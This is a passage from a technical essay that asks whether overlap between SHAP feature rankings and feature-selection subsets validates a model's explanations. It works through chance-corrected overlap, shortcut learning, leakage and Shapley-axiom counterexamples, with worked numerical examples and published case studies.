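| Model and search | Mean subset size | Shared with top 30 | Expected by chance | Share of top 30 | Chance share of top 30 | Share of subset | Corrected overlap |
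|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree, genetic | 69.4 | 16.8 | 15.9 | 56.0% | 53.0% | 24.2% | 0.06 |
| Decision tree, swarm | 65.8 | 15.0 | 15.1 | 50.0% | 50.2% | 22.7% | 0.00 |
| Random forest, genetic | 55.4 | 15.2 | 12.7 | 50.7% | 42.3% | 27.7% | 0.15 |
| Random forest, swarm | 60.0 | 16.0 | 13.7 | 53.3% | 45.8% | 26.7% | 0.14 |
| XGBoost, genetic | 59.8 | 14.0 | 13.7 | 46.7% | 45.6% | 23.4% | 0.02 |
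| XGBoost, swarm | 68.2 | 14.4 | 15.6 | 48.0% | 52.1% | 20.9% | −0.08 |

The share of the subset expected to overlap by chance is 30/131, or 22.9%, in every row. With either denominator, the overlap is close to what a random subset of the same size would give. The searches kept about half of all the features, so keeping about half of the top features does not indicate moderate agreement.

For a single run, the number of features that overlap by chance has a standard deviation of about 2.4, so the average of five independent random draws would have a standard error of about 1.1. Four of the six variants are within about one standard error of chance. The two random forest variants are 2.5 and 2.3 features above it, a little over two standard errors each. With six comparisons, one such result would not be surprising, and two are at most weak evidence that the searches were slightly more likely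 to select features that the random forest relied on. Even if the whole excess is real, it is only two or three features out of 30.

Lee and colleagues say the results diverge because SHAP describes a fitted model, while the searches look for combinations of features that predict well after retraining. They may be right, but chance-level overlap is no evidence for this explanation, because selecting features at random would produce the same overlap. The searches may not have been very selective. Lee and colleagues' summary score for predictive performance, averaged over both classes and all twelve diseases, changed by no more than 0.003 after selection. If many different halves of the feature list predict equally well, the validation score provides little basis for choosing among them.

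Their stability figures fit this suspicion. For the full models, the global top-30 sets from different splits had average Jaccard indices of 0.77 for the decision tree, 0.93 for the random forest and 0.89 for XGBoost, compared with about 0.13 for random sets. For models trained on the selected subsets, the averages were only 0.27 to 0.32. The figures for individual diseases also fell, from 0.42–0.71 to 0.24–0.29.

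A reduced model can only rank the features that its search kept, so low overlap between runs does not by itself show that SHAP becomes erratic on the smaller models. Suppose each search keeps a random fraction $q$ of the features and the SHAP order never changes. A feature in one run's top 30 is then available in another run with probability $q$, so the two runs share about $30q$ features and have a Jaccard index of about $q/(2-q)$. For the subset sizes in the table, this index is between 0.27 and 0.36, which is nearly the same as the global figures that Lee and colleagues observed.

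They write that the overlap percentages "describe set membership only" and are not evidence of explained variance or of causal or clinical importance. They also warn against treating the SHAP rankings and the selected subsets as interchangeable. They report no significance tests because their five splits reuse many of the same people.

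## The view that agreement supports the explanation

Many researchers take a large overlap between the two feature lists as support for both the network and the attribution method. An attribution method uses a trained network and a reference input, while a t-test uses neither. If the network's ranking were an artefact of the reference input, or if the network had fitted noise, we would not expect a t-test to pick the same features. The overlap therefore suggests that the network uses real signal and that the attribution method found it.

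Physicists have used the same reasoning. Early in the twentieth century, Jean Perrin compared several methods of measuring Avogadro's number, the number of molecules in one mole of a substance, and found that their results agreed. *Robustness and Independent Evidence* discusses this case as an argument from coincidence, according to which the agreement would be a miracle if matter did not consist of molecules.

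Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, apply the argument to explanations of neural networks. If several methods prone to different errors give the same explanation, that explanation is unlikely to be an artefact of any one of them. *XALIGN* (2026), which compares explanation methods with each other, calls agreement "a practical indicator of explanation robustness". Two of its methods are versions of SHAP, though, so some of their agreement is unsurprising. A t-test or a genetic search has much less in common with SHAP, so its agreement with SHAP should be more informative.

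### Overlap as a likelihood ratio

Let $C$ be the claim that the network relies on real signal and that the attribution method has found the features that carry it. Let $O$ be the observed overlap. Bayes' theorem gives

$$\frac{P(C \mid O)}{P(\text{not } C \mid O)} = \frac{P(C)}{P(\text{not } C)} \times \frac{P(O \mid C)}{P(O \mid \text{not } C)}$$

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. Overlap supports the claim only to the extent that it is more probable when the claim is true than when the claim is false. If overlap is equally probable either way, the ratio is 1 and the overlap is no evidence.

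Suppose a data set has 100 features, and the network's top ten and a selected subset of ten share at least six. Two random sets of ten would overlap this much about three times in 100,000. Suppose also that the probability of this overlap is 0.6 if the claim is true. It is below 1 because small samples and redundant features can make the lists differ even when both methods work. If a random ranking were the only alternative, the likelihood ratio would be about 19,000, and the overlap would be almost conclusive evidence for the claim.

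But the claim can also be false because both procedures make the same mistake. Say that this accounts for 30% of the ways in which the claim could be false, and that a shared mistake produces the overlap with the same probability of 0.6. Then

$$P(O \mid \text{not } C) = 0.7 \times 0.00003 + 0.3 \times 0.6 \approx 0.18$$

and the likelihood ratio is only 0.6/0.18, or 3.3. Someone who began at 50% should now believe the claim with a probability of 77%. If the lists had shared fewer than six features, the ratio would have been 0.4/0.82, or 0.49, and the probability would have dropped to 33%.

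More generally, if shared mistakes make up a proportion $s$ of the ways to be wrong, and they produce the overlap as reliably as the truth does, the likelihood ratio cannot exceed $1/s$. This limit depends on $s$, which no overlap index measures, so neither a larger overlap nor a third selector that makes the same mistake raises it. Chance overlap, which the corrected indices remove, has almost no effect on the result in this example.

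These probabilities are invented, and real ones are hard to obtain. Schuster and Boge acknowledge that the studies they cite show only that disagreement undermines trust. How strongly agreement correlates with correct explanations still needs to be measured on benchmarks where the correct explanation is known.

They do propose a check on one kind of false agreement, which is that methods should give different explanations for different models. They cite a study in which several types of saliency map, the image version of attribution scores, looked very similar for trained networks and networks with random weights. The equivalent check here is to train a network on shuffled labels, rank its features, and compare that ranking with the subset selected on the real labels. Any overlap beyond chance cannot come from what the network learned about the target, but it could come from the scale of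 the features, for example. Features with a wide numerical range tend to get large attribution scores even in an untrained network, and tests on gene counts have more power for highly active genes, so both lists could include the same genes for reasons unrelated to the disease.

### Tests with planted features

In a planted-feature test, the experimenter generates the data and so knows which features are informative. The experimenter then trains a network on all the features and counts how many of the planted ones reach the top of the attribution ranking. This count directly measures how often attribution finds informative features.

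Suwa and colleagues ran two such tests. One used 500 examples with 50 binary features, and the label depended on whether two particular features differed (the XOR function). The network's accuracy was 99.9%, and every attribution method ranked those two features in the top two places in all 11 rounds of cross-validation. A single random ranking would put them there once in 1,225 attempts on average.

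The larger test has 3,000 examples and 100 features, 30 of them informative. Suwa and colleagues placed clusters of examples at the corners of a 30-dimensional cube and assigned each cluster to one of two classes. Integrated gradients, DeepLIFT, Gradient SHAP, feature ablation and a smoothed version of integrated gradients ranked 96% to 99% of the informative features in their top 30, compared with the 30% expected from random choice.

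The perfect top-2 overlap with a rank correlation close to zero, mentioned earlier, comes from the XOR test. The low correlation doesn't indicate failure, because the other 48 features are noise and their order changes from round to round. If two features always rank at the top and the other 48 fall in random order, the expected Spearman correlation is 0.12. The same calculation for the larger data set, with 30 planted features, gives 0.63. The five methods scored 0.75 to 0.76 there, so the order of features within the planted and noise groups was partly reproducible too.

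How much a low overlap means also depends on the selector. On the XOR data, a filter that scores features one at a time cannot detect the relationship, so it would choose almost at random. Its choices would usually include neither of the network's top two features, even though the network and the attribution method are both right. $P(O \mid C)$ is therefore close to zero for that filter, and a lack of overlap is no reason to doubt the network.

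A network may not use every informative feature. *XAI-Units* (2025) argues that planted features are a trustworthy standard only for a handcrafted model, because a trained network may find another way to predict the label. It therefore pairs each synthetic data set with a network whose weights are set by hand. The objection hardly applies to XOR, since no network could reach 99.9% accuracy without both planted features. It matters more with 30 planted features, because a network might do well without a few of them. The 1% to 4% that the attribution methods missed could be their own errors or features that the network ignored.

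The objection matters most for benchmarks that evaluate the size of each attribution score. *AGOP-IxG* (2026) trains networks on synthetic data with 20 features, five or six of them informative, and derives the correct attribution for each example from the formula that generated the labels. A network can predict the right class without reproducing that formula, and the benchmark would then penalize an accurate description of the network.

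Success on planted features does not necessarily carry over to small biological data sets. Suwa and colleagues also tested a liver data set with 48 samples and more than 22,000 gene measurements. They repeated the ranking on training sets that shared most of their samples. For the same five attribution methods, the top 100 features from different rounds had average Jaccard indices of only 0.12 to 0.26, or roughly 22 to 42 shared features out of 100. This overlap is far above the roughly half a feature expected by chance, but a ranking that changes this much when the data change slightly is unlikely to match a separate selector closely, even if the network has found real signal.

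### A brain-age competition

In *Brain Age Prediction With Morphological Features Using Deep Neural Networks*, Lombardi, Monaco and colleagues (2021) describe their entry in a 2019 competition to predict people's ages from brain scans. They summarised each scan in 389 measurements, such as the thickness of a cortical region or the volume of a fluid-filled ventricle. They fitted a deep network, a lasso, a random forest and a support vector machine (used here to fit a linear predictor) on each of 100 overlapping samples of the training data. They then merged each method's 100 rankings of the measurements into one.

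The network's and the lasso's top ten features overlapped by "around 70%". Lombardi and colleagues define overlap as the Jaccard index, so the figure corresponds to eight shared features out of ten. Chance would give 0.26. The network's ranking came from the weights in its early layers, not from attribution scores on individual examples, so the result is only indirect evidence about attribution methods, but it shows that a deep network and a linear model can rank nearly the same few features highest.

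The random forest and the support vector machine also overlapped by around 70% with each other, but the network's list differed from both of theirs. A researcher who had run only those two methods would have found equally strong agreement on a different list. The network and the lasso made the smallest errors on held-out people (4.6 and 5.8 years on average). This accuracy is a reason to prefer their list, but their overlap gives no additional reason.

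All four methods also learned from the same scans, which came from 17 sites with average participant ages ranging from 21 to 70. If scanners at different sites measure cortical thickness slightly differently, a measurement that partly reflects the scanner will help predict age, and both the network and the lasso could use it. Lombardi and colleagues found systematic errors in predicted age at particular sites for all their models, but they did not test whether site differences affected the rankings.

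The network's top 30 features include the ventricles and the thalamus, which earlier research had linked to ageing. This support from outside the data is good evidence that the measurements carry real signal, but weaker evidence that the network depends on them. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021) notes that a model can perform well by using signals other than the ones experts expect, so a match with scientific knowledge makes an explanation plausible without showing that it is faithful to the model.

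### An exact match among liver patients

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical characteristics of pyogenic liver abscess patients with multiple organ dysfunction syndrome*, report perfect agreement. They studied 540 patients with bacterial liver abscesses, 67 of whom developed multiple organ failure. On data from 378 of the patients, the lasso kept 18 variables, Boruta kept 13, and recursive feature elimination kept eight, all of which were also in the other two lists. Chen and colleagues then trained XGBoost, a tree-based model, and ranked its inputs by mean absolute SHAP value, and the top eight were the same eight variables.

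However, XGBoost received only variables that at least one selector had kept. The lasso's list contains everything in the other two except fibrinogen, a clotting protein, so the pool held 19 of the 29 variables that Chen and colleagues tabulate. Two random sets of eight variables share 3.4 on average when drawn from 19, compared with 2.2 when drawn from all 29. The chance that they match exactly is about one in 76,000 with 19 variables and one in 4.3 million with 29. Screening the variables first made an exact match by chance 57 times more likely, but chance is still not a serious explanation.

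The match therefore gives the explanation some support, because SHAP and the selectors separate the same eight variables from 11 weaker ones. But XGBoost never received the other ten variables, so the match is no evidence about them. Pulmonary infection was one of the ten, although 25% of the patients with organ failure had it, compared with 12% of the other patients (p = 0.005). If the model had included all 29 variables, pulmonary infection might have ranked in the top eight, and the two sets would no longer have matched.

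The four procedures are also not four separate confirmations, because they all used the same 378 patients. A variable that happened to differ between the groups in that sample would have looked strong in all four. When Chen and colleagues put the eight variables into a logistic regression, only five were independently associated with organ failure. The final model's AUC, the probability that it ranks a random patient with the outcome above a random patient without it, was 0.83 on the training patients and 0.75 on the rest.

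One of the five is septic shock, and the definition of the outcome may contribute to the agreement on it. Chen and colleagues diagnosed organ failure partly from treatments such as vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, and patients in septic shock normally receive them. Any competent selector or model would choose septic shock on these data because it is almost part of the outcome being predicted.

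### Circular comparisons and leakage

The pool restriction can be removed simply by giving the model every feature that the selectors had. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) partly does this in a study of 32,768 features extracted from inside a language model. A filter reduces them to 116, but SHAP scores for a linear classifier cover all 32,768. Comparing the two lists would still be circular, because the filter keeps only features with a non-zero weight in the linear classifier, and a feature with zero weight always has a SHAP score of zero. The top SHAP features would therefore pass that part of the filter automatically. A complete ranking is not enough if the selection method uses the model that it is supposed to check.

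The same study computes its filter on a validation set and never on the final test data. This prevents leakage, in which information from the test data influences the choice of features or the model. Suppose there are 10,000 features of pure noise and 100 examples, 80 for training and 20 for testing. The feature most correlated with the target will have a correlation of nearly 0.4 by chance. If the selector uses all 100 examples, the feature it picks will on average have about the same correlation in the 20 test examples as in the other 80.

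A network trained on the 80 examples can then learn to use this feature, and the attribution method will correctly rank it high. The selector has picked it too, so the lists agree. The network also appears to predict well on the test examples, because the selector chose the feature partly for its correlation there. If the selector used only the 80 training examples, the lists could still agree by chance, but the feature's expected correlation in the test examples would be zero, and the network's poor predictions there would show that the training correlation was accidental.

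Splitting the training data is a stricter precaution. If the selector uses one half and the network learns from the other, they cannot both pick a feature because of the same sampling accident. Each method then has less data, so both lists become less reliable, which is a serious drawback when there are only a few dozen patients. The split also does not protect against errors present throughout the data.

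### Shortcuts that both lists share

A shortcut is an error of that kind. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) gives a formal definition that divides the input into a core part and a spurious part. In the training data, the spurious part carries information about the target that the core part lacks:

$$z_{\text{spurious}} \not\perp y \mid z_{\text{core}}$$

Once the model is in use, this information is gone, and the spurious part is independent of $y$ given the core part. In shortcut learning, the model relies on the spurious part.

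Training favors any feature that predicts the target in the collected data, and so does feature selection. Both lists will therefore tend to include a strong shortcut, however different the procedures are. The overlap may still be good evidence that the attribution method described the network correctly, but it is not evidence that the network uses real signal, because a shortcut and a cause of the disease would produce the same agreement.

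*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) documented a shortcut of this sort in chest X-rays. At Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, 34.2% of the images showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at the National Institutes of Health. A neural network identified an image's hospital correctly more than 99.9% of the time. Ranking the images by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861 for pneumonia.

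The network trained to detect pneumonia on both hospitals' images scored 0.931 on new images from the same two hospitals, but only 0.815 on images from Indiana. It scored 0.805 within Mount Sinai alone and 0.733 within NIH, which means much of its apparent skill came from telling the hospitals apart. Zech and colleagues then built training sets in which only the pneumonia rates differed. When the two hospitals had equal rates, the network performed consistently in Indiana. When the rates differed roughly tenfold, its scores on the original hospitals improved, but the improvement did not carry over to Indiana.

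If the same patients were put in a table with a column for the hospital, a filter would select that column. Zech and colleagues compared the pneumonia rates with a chi-squared test, as a filter would, and got p < 0.001. A network trained on the table would very likely use the column too, because it helps predict pneumonia, so the column would appear near the top of both lists.

Shortcuts are rarely labelled so clearly in real tables. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (2025) notes that hospitals differ in which tests they order, so the presence or result of a blood test can reveal where a patient was treated. Gene data have a similar problem. *Domain-Adversarial Neural Network and Explainable AI for Reducing Tissue-of-Origin Signal* (2025) describes a network that predicts death from cancer across many tumour types. Many of the genes that SHAP ranks highest are markers of particular tissues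 and do not predict death consistently across cancers, even though the network's training was designed to suppress tissue information. Survival differs between cancers, so a statistical test on the pooled patients would probably favour some of the same genes. Whether these genes count as shortcuts depends on the purpose. They help predict survival in a similar mix of cancers, but they would mislead someone looking for genes that make a given cancer more deadly.

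Using a simpler or very different model offers little protection. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained deep networks on COVID-positive X-rays from one source and negative ones from another. The networks lost half their predictive performance on images from other hospitals. They had relied partly on the left and right markers on the X-rays, which differed in style between the sources. DeGrave and colleagues confirmed this by swapping the markers between images, which changed the predictions more than swapping random patches of the same size. A logistic regression on features from a fixed, pre-trained network lost just as much performance on the outside images. *AGRI-Fidelity* (2026), which evaluates explanations of models that detect poultry disease from sound, describes the same problem with agreement in general.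 A spurious background sound that persists throughout the recordings can look robust because every model and explanation method picks it up.

Researchers can sometimes check whether a suspected shortcut is available. In *Transfer learning for predicting acute myocardial infarction using electrocardiograms*, the concern was that the network could recognise the recording machine and infer the risk of a heart attack from it. A random forest given only the machine's location, software version and cart number had an AUC of 0.495, no better than guessing. By comparison, the AUC for the hospital in Zech and colleagues' data was 0.861. An AUC near 0.5 lowers $s$ and so strengthens the argument from agreement, but only for the shortcuts that were tested.

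### Selecting features on data from another source

Defenders of the argument can reply that the selector does not have to use the network's data. If it runs on patients from another hospital, a shortcut specific to the first hospital should not appear on its list. In the pneumonia example, a selector that used only the Indiana patients could not pick the hospital column, because every patient would have the same value in it. A feature that appeared both in that selector's subset and in the ranking of the network trained in New York and at the NIH would therefore have support that the hospital column could not have.

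This reply is correct, but selecting on outside data removes only the shared mistakes that are specific to one source. If those make up two-thirds of the possible shared mistakes, $s$ falls from the earlier 0.3 to 0.1, and the upper limit on the likelihood ratio rises from 3.3 to 10. At even starting odds, a large overlap could then raise the probability of the claim to about 91%, compared with 77% before. A small overlap becomes harder to interpret, because the disease, the patients or the measurements may differ between the two places.

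Oh and Jin (2026) argue in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* that outside data can expose a shortcut only if the shortcut varies between sources. If a spurious feature tracks the disease in every available population, a model that uses it makes the same predictions as one that uses the real signs, and testing on those populations cannot distinguish the two. They give the example of how patients are positioned for an X-ray, which DeGrave and colleagues found to differ between COVID-positive and COVID-negative images in both of their data sets. A selection method run on either data set could choose positioning if it were recorded as a feature.

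One patient who was sick but positioned like a healthy person would distinguish the two models. Oh and Jin write that if no such patient turns up in ordinary data, researchers have to create the case by editing an image, or find a ward that positions everyone the same way. Either step requires some idea beforehand of what the shortcut might be. Zech and colleagues could build training sets with equal pneumonia rates at both hospitals because they already suspected that the hospital was the problem.

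## The view that the two lists answer different questions

An attribution ranking orders the inputs by how much one fitted network's outputs depend on them. A selection method is meant to find features that would be enough to train a model on, whatever weights the model ends up with. Researchers who stress this difference argue that both lists can be right and still share few features, so a low overlap need not count against the network or the attribution method.

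*MinShap* (Zheng and Raskutti, 2026) explains the difference in terms of redundancy, since a feature may contribute a lot to a prediction even though the other features already contain all of its information. *Greedy PIG* (Axiotis, Abu-al-haija and colleagues, 2023) calls attribution and selection "inherently different tasks" but then treats both as versions of one search problem.

The argument concerns $P(O \mid C)$, the probability of a large overlap when the network and the attribution method are both sound. The earlier example set it at 0.6, and a small overlap then lowered the probability that both are sound from 50% to 33%. If the lists answer such different questions that even sound methods (or shared mistakes) produce a large overlap only 10% of the time, a small overlap lowers that probability only from 50% to 48%.

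### True to the model or true to the data

The same tension exists within attribution, because the two versions of SHAP fill in absent features differently. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) calls them interventional and observational. The interventional version fills in absent features without using the values of the known ones, while the observational version uses those values. In a linear model, a feature's interventional score is its weight times its value's distance from the mean, even when features are correlated, so a feature with zero weight always scores zero. An observational score can be non-zero for any feature that helps predict the model's output, even if the model never uses it.

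Chen and colleagues consider the model $x_1 + 2x_2 + 3x_3$ at the point $(1,1,1)$, with standard normal features. The interventional scores are 1, 2 and 3. If $x_2$ and $x_3$ have correlation $\rho$, their observational scores are $2 + \rho/2$ and $3 - \rho/2$. At a correlation of 0.99 these are 2.495 and 2.505, so the two features score almost the same despite their different weights.

In an example with real data, they fitted a linear model of five-year mortality to US health survey data, using age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference but not body mass index. The interventional version gave body mass index a score of zero, while the observational version gave it some importance because it is correlated with the features in the model. Critics of the observational version regard it as an error to give importance to a feature the model does not use. Others object that the interventional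 version, like other forms of masking, can run the model on impossible inputs.

Chen and colleagues argue that the right choice depends on the purpose. Someone refused a loan, for example, wants to know about the bank's model. The researchers trained a logistic regression on loan data, ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, and replaced as many as ten features with their averages, in ranked order. The predicted risk of default fell much further with the interventional ranking. That result was nearly guaranteed, because in a linear model the interventional score is exactly the change from setting a feature to its average.

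A biologist looking for genes cares about the disease rather than one model of it. Chen and colleagues took real gene measurements from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response as the sum of 40 randomly chosen genes out of 1,000, plus noise. They fitted a lasso and ranked the genes by both observational and interventional attributions. The observational ranking recovered more of the 40 genes at every position in the list. The interventional ranking improved when they replaced the lasso with an elastic net, a linear model whose penalty spreads weight over correlated features. How a model distributes weight during training can therefore change how much its attribution ranking overlaps with a selected subset, even if its predictions hardly change.

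*Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) takes a middle position, deriving a version of the Shapley value that uses both the model's output and how common each input is in the data. Most published rankings are interventional, though, so a comparison between SHAP and a t-test usually compares a description of a model with a description of the data.

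### Duplicates, XOR and suppressors

Three small examples show how the two lists can differ even when both are correct. In the linear examples, each feature is normally distributed with mean zero, so its mean absolute value is 0.80 times its standard deviation.

**A duplicated feature.** Let $x_2$ be an exact copy of $x_1$, let $x_3$ be independent of both, and give each a variance of 1. The target is $3x_1 + x_3$. A linear model predicts it perfectly with any weights on $x_1$ and $x_2$ that add up to 3. Weight decay, a common penalty on the sum of squared weights, favours an even split, which gives

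$$f(x) = 1.5x_1 + 1.5x_2 + x_3$$

The mean absolute interventional scores are 1.20, 1.20 and 0.80, so the top two features are the two copies. A selector that may keep two features does better with one copy and $x_3$, which together explain all of the target's variance, than with both copies, which explain 90%. Neither list contains a mistake, but they share only one of their two features, fewer than the 4/3 expected by chance.

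If the model puts all the weight on $x_1$ instead, the scores are 2.39, 0 and 0.80, and the top two features are $x_1$ and $x_3$. Both match the selected subset if the selector happened to keep $x_1$, but only $x_3$ matches if it kept $x_2$. Observational scores are 1.20, 1.20 and 0.80 for either set of weights, so using scores that are true to the data does not bring the ranking closer to the selected subset here.

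Adding more copies lowers each copy's score further. When four copies share the weight, each scores 0.60, and $x_3$ ranks first although it explains only a tenth of the variance.

In the XOR problem, $x_1$ and $x_2$ are independent fair coin flips coded 0 and 1, and the target is 1 when they differ and 0 otherwise. Neither feature alone has any mutual information with the target. A t-test does not detect them either, because each has a mean of one half in both classes.

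Now suppose that a network has learned the rule. At the input $(1,0)$ its output is 1. With no features known, the average output is 1/2, and it is still 1/2 when only one feature is known. The Shapley value of $x_1$ is then

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12\left(\tfrac12 - \tfrac12\right) + \tfrac12\left(1 - \tfrac12\right) = \tfrac14$$

and $x_2$ also scores 1/4. When the inputs are equal, both scores are −1/4. The mean absolute score is therefore 0.25 for each, compared with zero for any feature that the network ignores.

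A wrapper finds the pair if it starts with all the features and removes one at a time, because dropping either feature reduces accuracy from 100% to 50%. If it starts with none and adds one at a time, it misses the pair, because neither feature alone improves on 50% accuracy.

**A suppressor variable.** Suppose one sensor measures a signal plus some drift, and another measures the drift alone:

$$x_1 = s + n, \qquad x_2 = n, \qquad \text{target} = s$$

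The signal $s$ and the drift $n$ are independent. The model $x_1 - x_2$ predicts the target perfectly, although $x_2$ is uncorrelated with the target.

Let $s$ have variance 1 and $n$ variance 4. The interventional scores are $x_1$ and $-x_2$, with mean absolute values of 1.78 and 1.60. The second sensor scores 90% as high as the first, but a correlation filter gives it zero. The filter would keep only $x_1$, which explains 20% of the target's variance, although the two sensors together explain all of it. By Kohavi and John's definition, $x_2$ is strongly relevant because it supplies information that nothing else does. Observational SHAP also gives $x_2$ a nonzero score, with mean absolute values of 0.50 for $x_1$ and 0.36 for $x_2$.

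| Example | Top two by mean absolute SHAP | Filter scoring features singly | Best pair after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate | $x_1$, $x_2$ | $x_1$, $x_2$ | $x_3$ and either copy |
| XOR | $x_1$, $x_2$ | Neither | $x_1$, $x_2$ |
| Suppressor | $x_1$, $x_2$ | $x_1$ only | $x_1$, $x_2$ |

The choice of selector therefore matters as much as the distinction between attribution and selection. Only the filter agrees with the network's ranking when features are duplicated, and only the wrapper agrees in the case of XOR and suppressors. A researcher learns more from a low overlap by running both selectors than by running either alone.

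### The Shapley axioms and selection

The Shapley value is the only way of dividing a payoff among players that satisfies four axioms. The shares must add up to the whole payoff (efficiency). Players who contribute equally to every group must get equal shares (symmetry). A player who never contributes must get nothing (the dummy axiom). When two games are added together, each player's share must be the sum of their shares in the separate games (additivity). In feature selection, the players are features, and the payoff $V(S)$ is usually how well a model predicts from the features in $S$. In *Shapley values for feature selection*, Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen (2021) use toy counterexamples to argue that the axioms can work against the goals of selection.

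Duplicates cause trouble because symmetry requires the two copies to have equal scores, while a good subset contains only one of them. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, give the corresponding property for selectors: if an optimal subset contains one of two identical contributors, replacing it with the other gives another optimal subset. They find no counterpart to efficiency or additivity, and the properties that do carry over do not determine a unique selector.

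A further problem is that Shapley values average over all groups of features. Suppose three passengers share a taxi along one road, and the fare depends only on the farthest destination. Alone they would pay 3, 7 and 10. The Shapley value divides the fare of 10 into 1, 3 and 6, which seems fair. But if the passengers are features and the fare is predictive performance, the third feature achieves the full performance alone, and the others get their positive scores from groups that leave it out. Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023), in *Feature Importance*, question why importance should depend on submodels for all these groups. They also doubt that importance should be additive when features interact.

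Ordinary data can have the same structure as the taxi fare. Zheng and Raskutti consider a chain in which $x_1$ influences $x_2$, $x_2$ influences $x_3$, and $x_3$ influences the target, with independent noise of variance 1 added at each step. Individually, $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ explain 1, 2 and 3 units of the target's variance, and any group explains as much as its best member. The Shapley values are 2/6, 5/6 and 11/6, so $x_2$ gets a substantial score although it adds nothing once $x_3$ is known.

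In the chain, the feature that matters ranks first, but in other cases the top-ranked features may not be the best ones to select together. Suppose features B and C each achieve a performance of 8 alone, using both is no better than using one, and A always adds 2. The Shapley values are 2 for A and 4 each for B and C. The two top-ranked features, B and C, achieve 8 together, while A with either of them achieves 10.

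Ma and Tourani (2020), in *Predictive and Causal Implications of using Shapley Value for Model Interpretation*, prove a more extreme result about the Markov boundary, the smallest set of features that makes all the others uninformative about the target. A redundant feature outside this set can have a larger Shapley value than all its members combined. For example, let the target be the XOR of A and B, and let C be a noisy copy of the target that carries 0.9 of its 1 bit of information. A and B together determine the target, so C is redundant. But C contributes 0.9 bits unless it is added last, so it contributes in two-thirds of the orders. Its Shapley value is 0.6, and A and B get 0.2 each.

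A high Shapley value therefore does not prove that a selector should keep a feature. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) makes the same point about irrelevant features with non-zero scores, and *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) makes it about single predictions. Low values are more informative. If adding a feature can never reduce $V$, a Shapley value of zero means that the feature adds nothing to any subset, so dropping it is safe. This guarantee does not apply to the mean absolute SHAP value.

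### When a zero score does not make a feature safe to drop

Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025), in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, show that a model can depend on a feature whose interventional SHAP value is zero on every possible data point. They build such models on a grid of two features, where real data occupy only some of the cells, for example a ring. Because SHAP values are linear in the model's outputs, they can use a linear program to search for these models. The program maximises the difference between the outputs in two cells that differ only in feature 1, while requiring feature 1's SHAP value to be zero in every occupied cell.

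A smaller case needs no computer. Suppose the data contain four equally common points, $(1,0)$, $(-1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(0,-1)$, and the model is

$$f(x_1, x_2) = x_1(1 - 4x_2^2)$$

On all four points the output is simply $x_1$. With two features, the SHAP value of $x_1$ is

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12\big[v(\{1\}) - v(\emptyset)\big] + \tfrac12\big[f(x) - v(\{2\})\big]$$

At $(1,0)$, $v(\{1\})$ is the average output when $x_1$ is fixed at 1 and $x_2$ is drawn from the whole data set. The output is 1 when $x_2$ is 0, which happens half the time, and −3 when $x_2$ is 1 or −1, so the average is −1. Both $v(\emptyset)$ and $v(\{2\})$ are zero because positive and negative values of $x_1$ cancel. The score for $x_1$ is therefore $\tfrac12(-1) + \tfrac12(1) = 0$. It is also zero at the other three points, so $x_2$ gets all the attribution even though the model returns $x_1$ on every real example.

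The outputs of −3 and 3 at the corners of the grid, where there are no data, cause the cancellation. Bhattacharjee and colleagues propose computing and averaging the scores over the product of the marginal distributions, in which each feature keeps its own distribution but is independent of the others. The analyst shuffles each column of the data separately and runs SHAP on the shuffled rows, without changing the model. In the example, a quarter of the shuffled rows are corner points, where $\phi_1$ is 2 or −2, so the mean absolute score of $x_1$ rises from 0 to 0.5.

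They prove that a feature has a SHAP value of zero at every point of this extended distribution if and only if the model's output does not depend on it there. They write the score of feature $i$ as $A_i f - B_i f$, where $A_i f$ averages the model's output over the cases in which feature $i$ is known and $B_i f$ averages it over those in which feature $i$ is absent. $B_i f$ cannot depend on feature $i$, because it averages that feature out. If the score is zero everywhere, $A_i f$ equals $B_i f$, so it cannot depend on feature $i$ either.

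The remaining step is to show that if $A_i f$ ignores feature $i$, then $f$ does too. The operator $A_i$ turns any function that ignores feature $i$ into another function that ignores it. If $A_i$ is also invertible, it cannot turn a function that depends on feature $i$ into one that ignores it, so $f$ must ignore the feature. The hard part is proving that $A_i$ is invertible. Bhattacharjee and colleagues use Lie theory, which deals with operators that nearly commute, to find a basis in which all the terms of $A_i$ are upper triangular matrices. One of these terms, for the case in which all features are known, returns $f$ unchanged. This term makes every diagonal entry of $A_i$ positive, so $A_i$ has an inverse.

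For scores that are small but not zero, they prove a bound. If the model's outputs lie between 0 and 1, there are $d$ features, and the mean absolute score over the extended distribution is at most $\epsilon$, then some function $g$ that ignores the feature satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x) - g(x))^2\big] < d^2 \epsilon$$

with the average again taken over shuffled data. A similar bound holds for Kernel SHAP, with an extra term for its sampling error. The bound is loose when there are many features. A constant prediction of 0.5 already has a squared error of at most 0.25, so with 100 features the bound says nothing useful until $\epsilon$ falls below 0.000025.

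The counterexamples are also contrived, and nobody trains a network to behave that way where there are no data. They show that low scores can mislead, not that they usually do. The theorem applies only to the fitted model. In the duplicate example, shuffling separates $x_1$ from its copy, so both keep large scores and neither passes the test for removal, although one of them would be enough for a retrained model.

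### SAGE, Greedy PIG and MinShap

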